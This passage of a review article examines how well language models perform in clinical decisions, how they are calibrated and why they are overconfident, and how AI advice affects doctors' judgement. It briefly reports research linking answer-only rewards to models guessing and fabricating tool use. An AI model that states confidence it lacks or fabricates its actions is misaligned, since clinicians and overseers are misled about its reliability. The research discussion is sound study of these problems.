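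Sivanathan and colleagues also cite an experiment with 1,298 members of the public. The models identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of written scenarios, but the figure fell below 34.5% when people described the problem themselves in a conversation. Sivanathan and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the models' failure to ask for missing details. That explanation seems incomplete, because they also report that the models often named the right condition during the conversation but it was missing from the final decision. Their article is an argument about AI that triages patients without a doctor, and eight of its 13 authors work for the company Atman Labs. The article is less relevant to a doctor who has already examined the patient and knows what to tell the model.

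The last explanation, that text alone favours the model, remains conjecture. The doctors in the emergency experiment could not see or examine the patients, so they lacked information they would normally use, while the model had its usual kind of input. In Narang (2026), *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior researchers, says that models are good at combining information that a physician has selected, but not at examining a patient or phoning other people to investigate. A comparison with doctors at the bedside would show how much this matters, but it would have to account for the model's use, in its later diagnoses, of notes by doctors who had examined the patient.

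### Do these results apply to products sold to clinicians?

Most of the evidence so far concerns general models, but many doctors use specialised products. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared two of these products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with three general models. It used 500 licensing-exam questions and 500 prompts from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations with grading criteria written by doctors.

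| System | Exam questions | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.2% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.6% | 90.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.4% | 87.7% |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 75.2% |

On the exam questions, neither product was significantly worse than Claude. The gap on HealthBench was much larger, but one reviewer objected in the journal's *Peer Review File* that OpenAI had made the benchmark, the model that graded the answers and the model that won. The reviewer also pointed out that the researchers used a direct software connection for the general models but had to type questions into the products' websites, where hidden settings may shorten or change the answers.

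Vishwanath and colleagues responded by testing newer general models. They used three models as graders and added 100 real questions that clinicians had put to a GPT system at NYU Langone, a hospital group in New York. Twelve doctors rated the answers from 1 to 4 without knowing which system had written them. The general models averaged 3.52 to 3.62, Google's free AI search summaries 3.27, OpenEvidence 3.24 and UpToDate 3.17. The doctors often disagreed about individual answers, but all 12 preferred the general models overall. The systems did not differ significantly in harmful content or invented facts, and OpenEvidence's lowest mark was for clarity.

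OpenEvidence demanded a retraction. In a competing study, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng and colleagues, 2026), 149 physicians compared answers to 187 questions from HealthBench and 620 that doctors had submitted to OpenEvidence. According to Spichak, OpenEvidence did better than the general models, but the company helped collect the data and paid the physicians.

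Each study took its real questions from users of the kind of system that did better in that study. Doctors probably ask a general chatbot different questions than they ask a medical literature search tool, so both results could be right for their own users. A fairer test would use questions from both groups and be run by someone independent of the companies.

Neither ranking shows which systems can detect their own errors. In the first version of the NYU comparison, the two products scored lowest or tied for lowest on every HealthBench theme, including seeking context and responding under uncertainty, but as a group they were significantly worse than the general models only on emergency referrals and on adapting answers to the reader's expertise. UpToDate declined to answer 19% of the real questions, while the general models declined 1–3%. This would be useful if UpToDate would have answered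 those questions badly, but the researchers did not test this. Hospitals therefore can't assume that a product is just as overconfident as a general model, or less so.

### Have the newest models improved?

The newest models answer almost all medical exam questions correctly. TechTarget reports MedQA scores of 99.7% for Claude Fable 5 and 99.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and a new OpenEvidence model answered all 660 questions correctly. A model with 99.7% accuracy would have an expected calibration error (ECE) of only 0.003 even if it always claimed certainty, so these questions can no longer reveal overconfidence.

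Recent models also do well at planning care from written cases. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus scored 90.3 out of 100 for the tests it proposed across 149 primary care cases, compared with 80.5 for GPT, 72.1 for Gemini and 66.9 for physicians. They ranked in the same order on treatment. About 21% of the physicians' cases were rated poor or very poor, compared with 5% of Opus's and 14% of Gemini's. This supports Brodeur and colleagues' finding that models can beat doctors at proposing what to do next, but proposing a good set of tests is easier than deciding after each result whether to keep looking.

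Ismail, Chen and Merali (2026), in *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models*, found much weaker results in five difficult scenarios. Clinicians wrote 184 criteria for the answers and weighted them by importance. Claude Opus 4.7 earned 47% of the weighted marks, GPT 5.4 38% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 37%. All three models missed 55 of the 108 critical criteria.

In one scenario, a patient came into hospital with heart failure, and a blood marker of strain on the heart then fell from 1,240 to 680. None of the models used the fall as evidence that the patient was no longer overloaded with fluid. Ismail and colleagues call this anchoring on the admission diagnosis, and it suggests that current models can still give too little weight to later evidence.

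The overall scores are weaker evidence of how common such failures are, because the researchers kept only scenarios on which the three models averaged below 60%. They also tested no doctors. A single obstetric scenario accounts for 33 of the 55 critical criteria that every model missed. Without that scenario, all the models missed the same 22 of the remaining 70 critical criteria, or 31%.

Ismail and colleagues also claim that the models pass trivial criteria and fail critical ones, but their figures only partly support this. The models met 80–90% of the trivial criteria, but there were only ten of these. They met 32–42% of the critical criteria and 24–45% of those one or two steps less important, so importance made little difference outside the trivial criteria.

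Long medical records are still difficult for the newest models. Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* tests them on fragmented records like those insurance reviewers read. An answer passes only if it is complete and nothing in it contradicts the record. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest pass rate, 43.9%, followed by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 41.7%.

The model with the most complete answers in this test is not the most accurate. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gives complete answers most often, 64.8% of the time, but only 41.7% of its answers pass, so more than a third of the complete ones must contradict the record. GPT-6.2 Sol has the highest accuracy, 98.9%, but is not among the top three for pass rate. If accuracy here means the share of answers without a contradiction, at most 43% of its answers can be complete. A reviewer who checks each of its statements against the record would find few errors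 but could still miss an important omission.

None of these tests of newer models measures whether stated confidence matches accuracy, but a telemedicine study that Sivanathan and colleagues describe is more informative. The system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of encounters where its confidence passed a set threshold and in 87.0% of the rest. The threshold also excluded 82.1% of the diagnoses that turned out to be unrelated to the true one. Sivanathan and colleagues fairly object that the 96.3% figure leaves out the harder cases. Still, the system's confidence helped find its worst errors, at least in patients with a single, fairly clear problem.

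Whether a model gathers enough evidence may depend on how developers set it up as well as on how new it is. Sivanathan and colleagues cite one experiment in which prompting a model to ask for more history lowered its diagnostic accuracy by as much as 11.3%. But in a randomized study of 13,917 people, systems that conducted a structured interview about symptoms before making a diagnosis did better than systems that let the user lead. Their lists of possible diagnoses were also more accurate than those of clinicians who read the same conversations. The study covered everyday symptoms, so it doesn't show whether a structured interview would uncover the one detail that points to a rare, dangerous disease.

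## Why do these systems sound surer than they should?

Researchers have proposed at least five causes of overconfidence in language models, and experiments support two of them. Tuning on human preferences can make small models state higher confidence, and the parts of a model that produce its confidence score respond only partly to whether the answer is right. The best-known explanation, that tests reward guessing, rests mainly on a mathematical argument. The other two, training on complete cases and the influence of a model's own earlier answers, are plausible, but there is little direct evidence that they cause overconfidence.

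### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has probability *p* of being right, answering scores *p* points on average, which beats abstaining whenever *p* is above zero. On a question with four options, even a blind guess scores 0.25 points on average. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that this argument is weaker for open questions, where guessing helps only if the model has some idea of the answer.

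Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a penalty for wrong answers. The test states a confidence threshold *t*, gives 0 for abstaining and deducts *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error. The expected score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, which matches the scoring of a full-confidence answer in RadLE 2.0. At 0.75 it is 3 points (the paper says 2, which is a slip), and at 0.9 it is 9. With a penalty of 9, a model with an 85% chance of being right loses half a point on average by answering, while one with a 95% chance gains half a point.

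This shows what a model should do to maximise its score, but it explains real models only if developers train or select them by such scores. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) adds an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost all of them and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains, but its accuracy is slightly lower, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would choose o4-mini.

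They also had four leading models answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This safeguard reduced errors, but it also lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61% and GPT-5's from 49% to 42%. When the prompt stated the scoring rule and each error lost a point, the safeguard improved all four models' scores. The experiment shows that ordinary scoring discourages a useful safeguard, but not that it made the models overconfident. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) concedes that evaluations do not directly cause the errors.

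The guessing argument is also a better explanation of why a model answers at all than of why it claims 95% confidence. A test that counts only right answers ignores stated confidence, so a guess scores the same whether the model reports 30% or 95%. Such a test rewards neither exaggerated nor accurate confidence.

Stating a penalty for wrong answers in the prompt doesn't reliably make models abstain when they should. The four leading models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 they still scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line included, raising the threshold from 0.5 to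 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

Poor self-knowledge can't be the whole reason, because the models barely responded to the threshold even when Moon told them the probability that their answer was right. This doesn't refute Kalai and colleagues, who argue about the scores that guide development rather than the wording of a prompt. Moon cites better evidence from an experiment by Mohamadi and colleagues. At high penalties, models each trained with a single fixed penalty did better than a cut-off applied to confidence from outside the model. Scoring during training can therefore affect when a model answers.

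### Tuning on human preferences

Kalai and colleagues also show why models make errors before anyone tunes them. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model trained to predict that text should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. But a model can make many errors and still be well calibrated. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's calibration chart for GPT-4, which shows that the model's probabilities matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards.

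Much of this later training uses human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers tune the language model to earn high scores from the reward model. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) attached a confidence score of 7 to 10 to one copy of an answer and a score of 0 to 3 to another. The reward models consistently gave the high-confidence copy a higher reward, even when the answer had lost the original comparison.

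Leng and colleagues then tuned two small models, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B. Standard tuning generally improved accuracy but worsened the expected calibration error (ECE) and discrimination. When they first retrained the reward model to reward high confidence only on good answers, the tuned models were better calibrated and about as accurate. A control version with the same prompts and the ordinary reward model did worse. Because changing the reward changed the result, this is strong evidence that preference tuning can cause overconfidence in models of this size.

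People seem to penalize hedging rather than reward added expressions of certainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found this pattern in the human choices used to train a reward model. The model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with added expressions of certainty 0.82, and hedged statements −1.86. Leaving out the hedge is enough to mislead a doctor, since "this is pneumonia" sounds much surer than "this is probably pneumonia".

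The evidence on larger models is less consistent. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites a 2023 study by Tian and colleagues in which preference tuning worsened the calibration of models' word probabilities but improved that of their stated percentages. Leng and colleagues found that stated confidence became less calibrated, so the effect probably depends on the model and the tuning method. Judged by the probability assigned to the chosen option, the preference-tuned versions of Moon's small models were 9.3 percentage points more overconfident on multiple-choice questions than the versions from the previous training stage. That comparison is observational, and the four model families are closely related. ICT&Health likewise reports that some tuning for helpfulness amplified overconfidence in the models from the script concordance study.

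Tuning may exaggerate a model's probabilities without destroying the information in them. Moon cites an earlier finding that tuned models looked badly calibrated until researchers adjusted a single number, the temperature, which makes all the probabilities more or less extreme. This adjustment can't add information about which answers are right, so that information must have survived the tuning.

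### Confidence scores are generated text

When a model writes "95%", it produces the number the same way as the rest of its answer, by predicting likely text. Nothing in this process requires it to check how often it was right on similar questions. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) had models choose one of ten confidence levels for each answer. On a set of trivia questions, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct chose one of the top two levels, centred on 85% and 95%, more than 80% of the time, but got only 72% of the questions right.

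*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated confidence scores to a small group of components in the models that raise the score whether or not the answer is correct. Changing only the ten most important components greatly improved calibration. Because the researchers changed the components directly, this is evidence of causation, not just correlation. It doesn't show how the components came to work this way, although the paper suggests that preference tuning may have contributed.

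A model may have better information about whether its answer is right than its stated confidence conveys. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that this information already exists in the model before calibration training, which mainly improves how the model puts it into words. After this training, most of the remaining errors came with low confidence. If models express this information poorly, that could help explain the low AUROCs in Naderi and colleagues' study.

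But reading a probability directly from the model doesn't necessarily give a doctor anything more useful. Gao and colleagues asked two older models whether hospital patients had a disease and converted the probabilities of the answers "Yes" and "No" into a risk. The risk was always between 0.323 and 0.337, so patients with and without the disease got practically the same number, and the ECE depended mostly on how common the disease was. It was 0.07 for sepsis, which 43% of the patients had, but 0.18 to 0.25 for arrhythmia and heart failure, which 16% and 11% had. The low ECE for sepsis is therefore not evidence that the models could recognise it.

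### Complete cases and earlier answers

A model trained mainly on exam questions and published cases, which are usually complete, may have had little practice asking for missing data. This would fit the incomplete work-ups in OncoRounds, but it is only a suggestion, because that study did not vary the models' training data.

In Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026), the researcher Maximin Lange describes models that gave the same confidence score for a patient from an unfamiliar setting as for a textbook case, when a thoughtful clinician would have asked for more information. His group's framework, BODHI, encourages models to seek context and hedge. It raised one model's rate of asking an appropriate clarifying question from under 8% to 97%, and another's from zero to about 74%. The tests used only written cases, but they show that these models could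 ask clarifying questions and usually didn't without the framework.

Models may fail to ask for missing information because they have had little practice at it, or because of how they are scored. Kalai and colleagues note that right-or-wrong grading gives no credit for requesting clarification. To separate the two explanations, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same cases with the same scoring, giving one copy all the findings at once and making the other request them.

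A model's earlier words can also affect its confidence. Once it has written "pulmonary embolism", that diagnosis becomes part of the input for the explanation and confidence score that follow. This is explicit in Boie and colleagues' method, where each model rates its own earlier answer.

This follows from how language models work, but it doesn't show that the rating will be too high, because seeing the answer again could also help a model notice a mistake. Zeng and Zhang's experiment with invented earlier risk estimates shows that a number in the record can pull a new estimate down as well as up. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) adds that tests that score only the final outcome cannot show where a wrong answer began. Most of the medical exam studies score only the final outcome, so they can't show how much of the overconfidence comes from models building on their own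 first answers.

### Does step-by-step reasoning help?

Yoon and colleagues found that writing out a long chain of reasoning usually improves a model's calibration. The reasoning could entrench a bad first guess, but it could also turn up reasons to doubt it. They compared six reasoning models with ordinary versions built from the same four base models, on six sets of questions. The reasoning model did better on every calibration measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons. The table shows three of the pairs on factual questions.

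| Model | Type | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | Ordinary | 51.7% | 0.297 | 0.720 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | Reasoning | 49.1% | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| GLM-4 | Ordinary | 64.0% | 0.246 | 0.643 |
| GLM-Z1 | Reasoning | 57.0% | 0.209 | 0.721 |
| EXAONE-3.5-Instruct | Ordinary | 51.1% | 0.302 | 0.721 |
| EXAONE-Deep | Reasoning | 45.2% | 0.288 | 0.743 |

All three reasoning models were less accurate than their ordinary counterparts but better calibrated, so higher accuracy can't explain the improvement. Yoon and colleagues attribute it to "slow thinking", such as considering alternatives and going back to correct a step. Calibration improved as the reasoning went on and worsened when the researchers removed these behaviours from the text. Telling a model to reason about its own confidence helped much less, apparently because considering another answer gives it a better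 reason to lower its confidence.

The reasoning models were still far from reliable. On difficult non-mathematical questions, all six had a Brier score above 0.25, which is worse than they would have scored by always stating 50% confidence. R1-Distill-Qwen's AUROC on these questions was 0.537, barely higher than its non-reasoning counterpart's 0.522.

*Thinking Out Loud* (2025) reports more mixed results. Reasoning models were better calibrated on problems that require a lot of reasoning. On factual questions, however, small models trained to imitate the written reasoning of stronger ones were often worse calibrated than ordinary models. R1-Distill-Qwen was trained similarly and did well on factual questions, but it has 32 billion parameters, so size may explain part of the disagreement.

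The reward used in training probably matters too. Reasoning training that rewards only correct final answers brings back the incentive to guess. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* makes this argument about Yin's finding, which links reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems to models fabricating tool use. The two image-reading models that almost always reported full confidence had also been trained with rewards for correct answers.

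Developers can also reward accurate confidence. *CALIBER* (2026) trains a model to estimate, before it reasons, how likely it is to solve the question and, afterwards, how likely its answer is to be right. This improved calibration on mathematics and general questions with little loss of accuracy. The harm therefore seems to come from what training rewards, not from reasoning itself.

None of these experiments on reasoning focused on medical decisions. A reasoning model had the best AUROC in Naderi and colleagues' gastroenterology test, but that score was only slightly better than chance. A doctor has some reason to prefer a reasoning model's confidence ratings to an ordinary model's, but a high rating is not a reason to skip checking an answer.

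## What happens to doctors' judgement when they use these tools?

Right advice from an AI tool helps doctors correct their mistakes, but wrong advice leads them to abandon correct answers. In most trials, the gains outweigh the losses, but doctors with the tool still score lower than the tool alone. Researchers know much less about how the tools affect doctors' confidence, because the main trials measured accuracy.

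### The effect of wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, describes an experiment from the summer of 2025 in which 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual resources. Half the doctors got error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three other doctors, who didn't know which group each answer came from, scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

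| Measure | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If the planted errors had no effect on those cases, first-choice accuracy in the other three was about 29 points lower than in the control group. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on doctors who read the wrong advice was probably even larger.

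The control group also had AI advice, so the trial measures how much worse doctors do with wrong advice than with right advice. It doesn't show whether doctors do better with AI or without it. Suppose that doctors without AI would have been right 75% of the time in the three altered cases, that right advice raised this to 90%, and that wrong advice lowered it to 61%. Of the 29-point difference between the groups, only 14 points would come from wrong advice misleading doctors, and the other 15 would come from right advice helping the control group. Qazi and colleagues attribute the whole difference to automation bias, but they would have needed a third group without AI to establish that.

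The trial shows that wrong advice can still mislead doctors after 20 hours of training. It can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had it. The 14 points also don't estimate everyday harm, because a good model is wrong in far fewer than half of ordinary cases. A later trial tested whether warning signals reduce the effect.

Experiments with older tools found similar harm. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell when Jabbour and colleagues gave them written cases with systematically biased AI recommendations. Adding visual explanations of the AI's output did not remove the effect. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review of automated advice in aviation, medicine and the military, which attributes such errors to problems with attention. People are most likely to skip their own checks when they have many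 other things to think about, as doctors on a busy ward usually do.

### Why a good model may add little

Doctors can also fail to benefit from a model that is right. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 US doctors an hour to work through up to six cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. The cases came from real patients and had never been public, so GPT-4 could not have memorised them. The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

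Goh and colleagues suggest that prompting explains the gap. They had refined their own prompt over several attempts, whereas the doctors got no training, and 29 of the 50 used language models less than once a month or not at all. Alternatively, doctors may have seen the right answer but kept their own. The scores don't show which explanation is right, but the saved chat transcripts might.

The scoring may also have favoured the model, because it gave points for each finding listed for or against a diagnosis. This rewards thorough writing, and the doctors had limited time. The model's lead is also imprecise because it is based on three runs through the six cases. The confidence interval for its lead over doctors without GPT-4 is 2 to 30 points.

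The trial took place in late 2023, and later trials found larger gains. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* lists two. Goh and colleagues tested decisions about patient care instead of diagnosis. McDuff and colleagues used a specially tuned Google model and 302 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 physicians in dermatology. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answer to each and could change their own. CORA is a tool that searches medical texts and cites its sources. The paper's counts imply that it gave the right answer in 644 of the 736 responses, or 87.5%.

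| Task | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, six cases (2024) | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Patient care, five cases (2025) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |
| Difficult journal cases (2025) | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% | 50% |
| Skin disease questions (2026) | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% | 71% |

The last column shows how far the AI moved doctors from their own score towards the AI's. This shift varies too much for a single figure to describe what doctors gain from a tool. *Better Together* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that doctors with GPT-4 in the patient-care trial also spent longer on each case. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the extra time.

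The order in which the doctor and the AI look at a case might also matter. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion first or second. Neither arrangement was clearly better than the AI alone.

As in Brodeur and colleagues' experiments, the AI did not have to collect the evidence itself, so its score alone doesn't show how well it would do without a doctor.

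### How accurate does the tool have to be?

An invented example shows how a tool can help doctors in one trial and harm them in another. In it, doctors working alone are right 75% of the time. They follow the tool's advice 80% of the time when it is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. When they don't follow the advice, they decide as they would have alone.

When the advice is right, the doctors who follow it are right, and 75% of the others are right anyway:

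$$0.80 \times 1 + 0.20 \times 0.75 = 0.95$$

When the advice is wrong, only doctors who ignore it can be right:

$$0.60 \times 0 + 0.40 \times 0.75 = 0.30$$

If the tool is right with probability *p*, the team's accuracy is

$$0.95p + 0.30(1-p) = 0.30 + 0.65p$$

The team does better than doctors alone when this exceeds 0.75, which requires

$$p > \frac{0.75 - 0.30}{0.65} \approx 0.69$$

Right advice raises the team's accuracy by 20 percentage points and wrong advice lowers it by 45, so the tool has to be right more than about 69% of the time to improve the team's accuracy overall. If half the advice is wrong, as it was for one group in the Pakistani trial, the team is right only 62.5% of the time.

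The threshold depends heavily on how well doctors recognise wrong advice:

| Follow right advice | Follow wrong advice | Tool must be right more than |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 75% |
| 80% | 60% | 69% |
| 80% | 40% | 60% |
| 80% | 20% | 43% |

Doctors who can't tell good advice from bad need a tool that is at least as accurate as they are. If they can tell, even a less accurate tool can help them, because it is sometimes right where they would have been wrong.

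In the original example, the team does better than the tool alone only if the tool is right less than about 86% of the time (0.30 / 0.35). Above that, doctors lose more correct answers by rejecting the tool's advice than they gain by using their own judgement. This may be why very accurate models scored higher alone than with doctors.

The calculation assumes that doctors are equally accurate whether the tool is right or wrong, but some cases are hard for both. If their errors overlap as much as possible, the 69% threshold rises to 75%, because a tool less accurate than the doctors would never correct them. If the errors overlap as little as possible, the threshold falls to 67%.

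Doctors also don't consult a tool about every case. *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians' interactions with AI* cites research showing that clinicians are generally good at recognising problems at or beyond the limits of their expertise. Suppose they consult the tool only when they would be right half the time on their own. The threshold then falls to 43%, or to 50% if they are so far outside their field that they follow wrong advice as often as right advice. A tool can therefore help more easily with unfamiliar problems, provided it isn't much less accurate on them.

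### When do doctors reject wrong advice?

Chanda and colleagues measured how often doctors followed right and wrong advice. Doctors whose first answer was wrong switched to CORA's right answer in 110 of 171 cases (64%). When they were right and CORA was wrong, they gave up their own answer in 17 of 48 cases (35%). With these rates and the doctors' unaided accuracy of 70.8%, the formula gives a threshold of about 57%. CORA's accuracy was far above that, so one would expect a sizeable gain.

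The improvement probably didn't come from just answering a second time. In 44 cases both the doctor and CORA were wrong at first, and none of those doctors ended up with the right answer.

Before giving their final answers, the doctors judged whether the sources CORA cited supported its answer. These judgements were closely associated with whether the doctors followed CORA's answer.

| | At least one source judged supportive | No source judged supportive |
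|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

A source that seems to support a wrong answer may therefore be dangerous. However, Chanda and colleagues overstate their finding when they write that perceived support "increased" the adoption of right advice, because they did not vary the sources at random. A doctor who already finds an answer convincing may also judge its sources more favourably, even though the researchers told participants to keep the two judgements separate. The bottom row also covers only 48 decisions.

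Checking sources was still useful. When most of the doctors who rated a question found a supportive source, CORA was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% when they did not. The hard part is noticing when a genuine source addresses a slightly different problem from the patient's.

### What happens in working clinics?

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested a tool during ordinary consultations, where, unlike in a written case, finding the answer is not the only task. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma in medicine, to work with or without the tool at 16 Kenyan clinics run by Penda Health. The tool used GPT-4o to read what the officer typed into the patient's record and automatically gave advice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study at the same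 clinics, describes the tool's traffic-light display: green means no action, yellow is advisory and red requires a review.

Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the difference, probably because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic treated 1,088 patients with AI and 401 without, while another treated 90 with AI and 585 without. The adjusted figure is the fairer comparison, but it isn't clear evidence of a benefit. The trial had too few failures to rule out a small effect, though it could rule out a large one.

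In a primary care trial, experts who reviewed 2,000 consultations were more likely to find the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate in the AI group. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) presents this as better decision-making. That may be right, but the tool responds to what clinicians write, so it could improve the notes more than the care. The trial found no difference in correct antibiotic use, malaria prescribing or the treatment of high blood pressure.

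Experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They considered 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts thought the clinician's response was justified in only 284 cases.

In this sample, clinicians neglected good advice more often than they accepted bad advice. But a review of red alerts can't detect the most likely form of automation bias with such a tool, which is going ahead with a mistaken plan because the light is green. To find those errors, experts would have to review consultations in which the tool showed a green light.

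Clinicians may also stop using a tool. Leibovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system*, studied SHAKED, a system built on several language models, in the emergency department of a large hospital. This was an early-stage evaluation, which checks whether a tool is safe and workable before a larger trial. They found that the system could be introduced safely, but its use fell steadily over four weeks. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, apparently writing about the same study, blames exhaustion. If he is right, doctors use the tool least when they are tired, which may be when they most need it.

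Tools with a narrower task have had clearer success in emergency departments. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Xi, 2026) summarises an evaluation by Taylor and colleagues in which nurses with an AI triage tool more accurately identified patients who needed critical care, and patients moved through the department faster. Such evidence is still limited. Only eight of the 20 studies reviewed in *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* had tested a tool in live or prospective use.

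Long-term use could also weaken doctors' ability to work without help. Shahar Shelly, who developed SHAKED, gave this warning at a conference, according to *בני אדם טועים יותר* ("Humans make more mistakes"), an article on the Israeli news site ynet (Shahaf, 2026). Agweyu and colleagues raise the same concern and cite an observational study of colonoscopy. Their own trial enrolled patients for less than three months and did not test clinicians without the tool afterwards, so it can't settle the question.

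### Confidence can rise faster than accuracy

A tool can make doctors both more accurate and more overconfident. In the invented example, suppose the tool is right 80% of the time. Doctors using it are then right 82% of the time, compared with 75% for doctors alone. They follow the tool in 76 cases out of 100, and 64 of those answers (84%) are right. Suppose also that doctors alone are 75% confident, which matches their accuracy, and that their confidence rises to 95% when they follow the tool and stays at 75% when they don't. With the tool, their mean confidence is 90%, which is eight points higher than their accuracy, even though their accuracy has improved by seven points.

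Explanations could plausibly raise confidence in this way. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The participants were answering multiple-choice and short factual questions, not treating patients.

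Evidence about doctors is less direct. *AI Consilium* cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained significant errors. A doctor can accept a diagnosis and still doubt it, so greater agreement does not necessarily mean greater confidence.

Neither Goh and colleagues nor Qazi and colleagues list doctors' confidence among their trials' outcomes. To measure the tools' effect on calibration, researchers would need to ask doctors for a probability before and after they see the advice, and compare both with the correct diagnosis. They would also need to include some wrong advice, because a tool that is nearly always right would make almost any increase in confidence look justified.

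The difference matters because doubt often prompts doctors to order another test or call a colleague. In the example, doctors working alone make 25 errors in 100 cases, all at 75% confidence. With the tool they make 18, but they are 95% confident in 12 of those wrong answers and are least likely to check them.

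## Do managers decide better or worse after consulting AI?

The few experiments on business decisions suggest that managers, like doctors, decide better when the AI handles the task well and worse when it doesn't. In the best-known experiment, managers forecast Nvidia's share price less accurately after consulting ChatGPT, but one share price is too little evidence to conclude that AI makes managers worse at deciding in general. Much of the other research tests language models without managers, so it shows what advice managers might get but not what they would do with it.

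### Forecasting Nvidia's share price

In *Research*, a Harvard Business Review article, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) describe an experiment in which managers and executives forecast the price of Nvidia shares a month ahead. Nvidia makes the chips that power much of AI, and its share price had risen sharply. Participants saw a recent price chart and made a first forecast privately. The researchers then randomly assigned them to discuss the stock in small groups or to consult ChatGPT without talking to anyone, and everyone made a second forecast.

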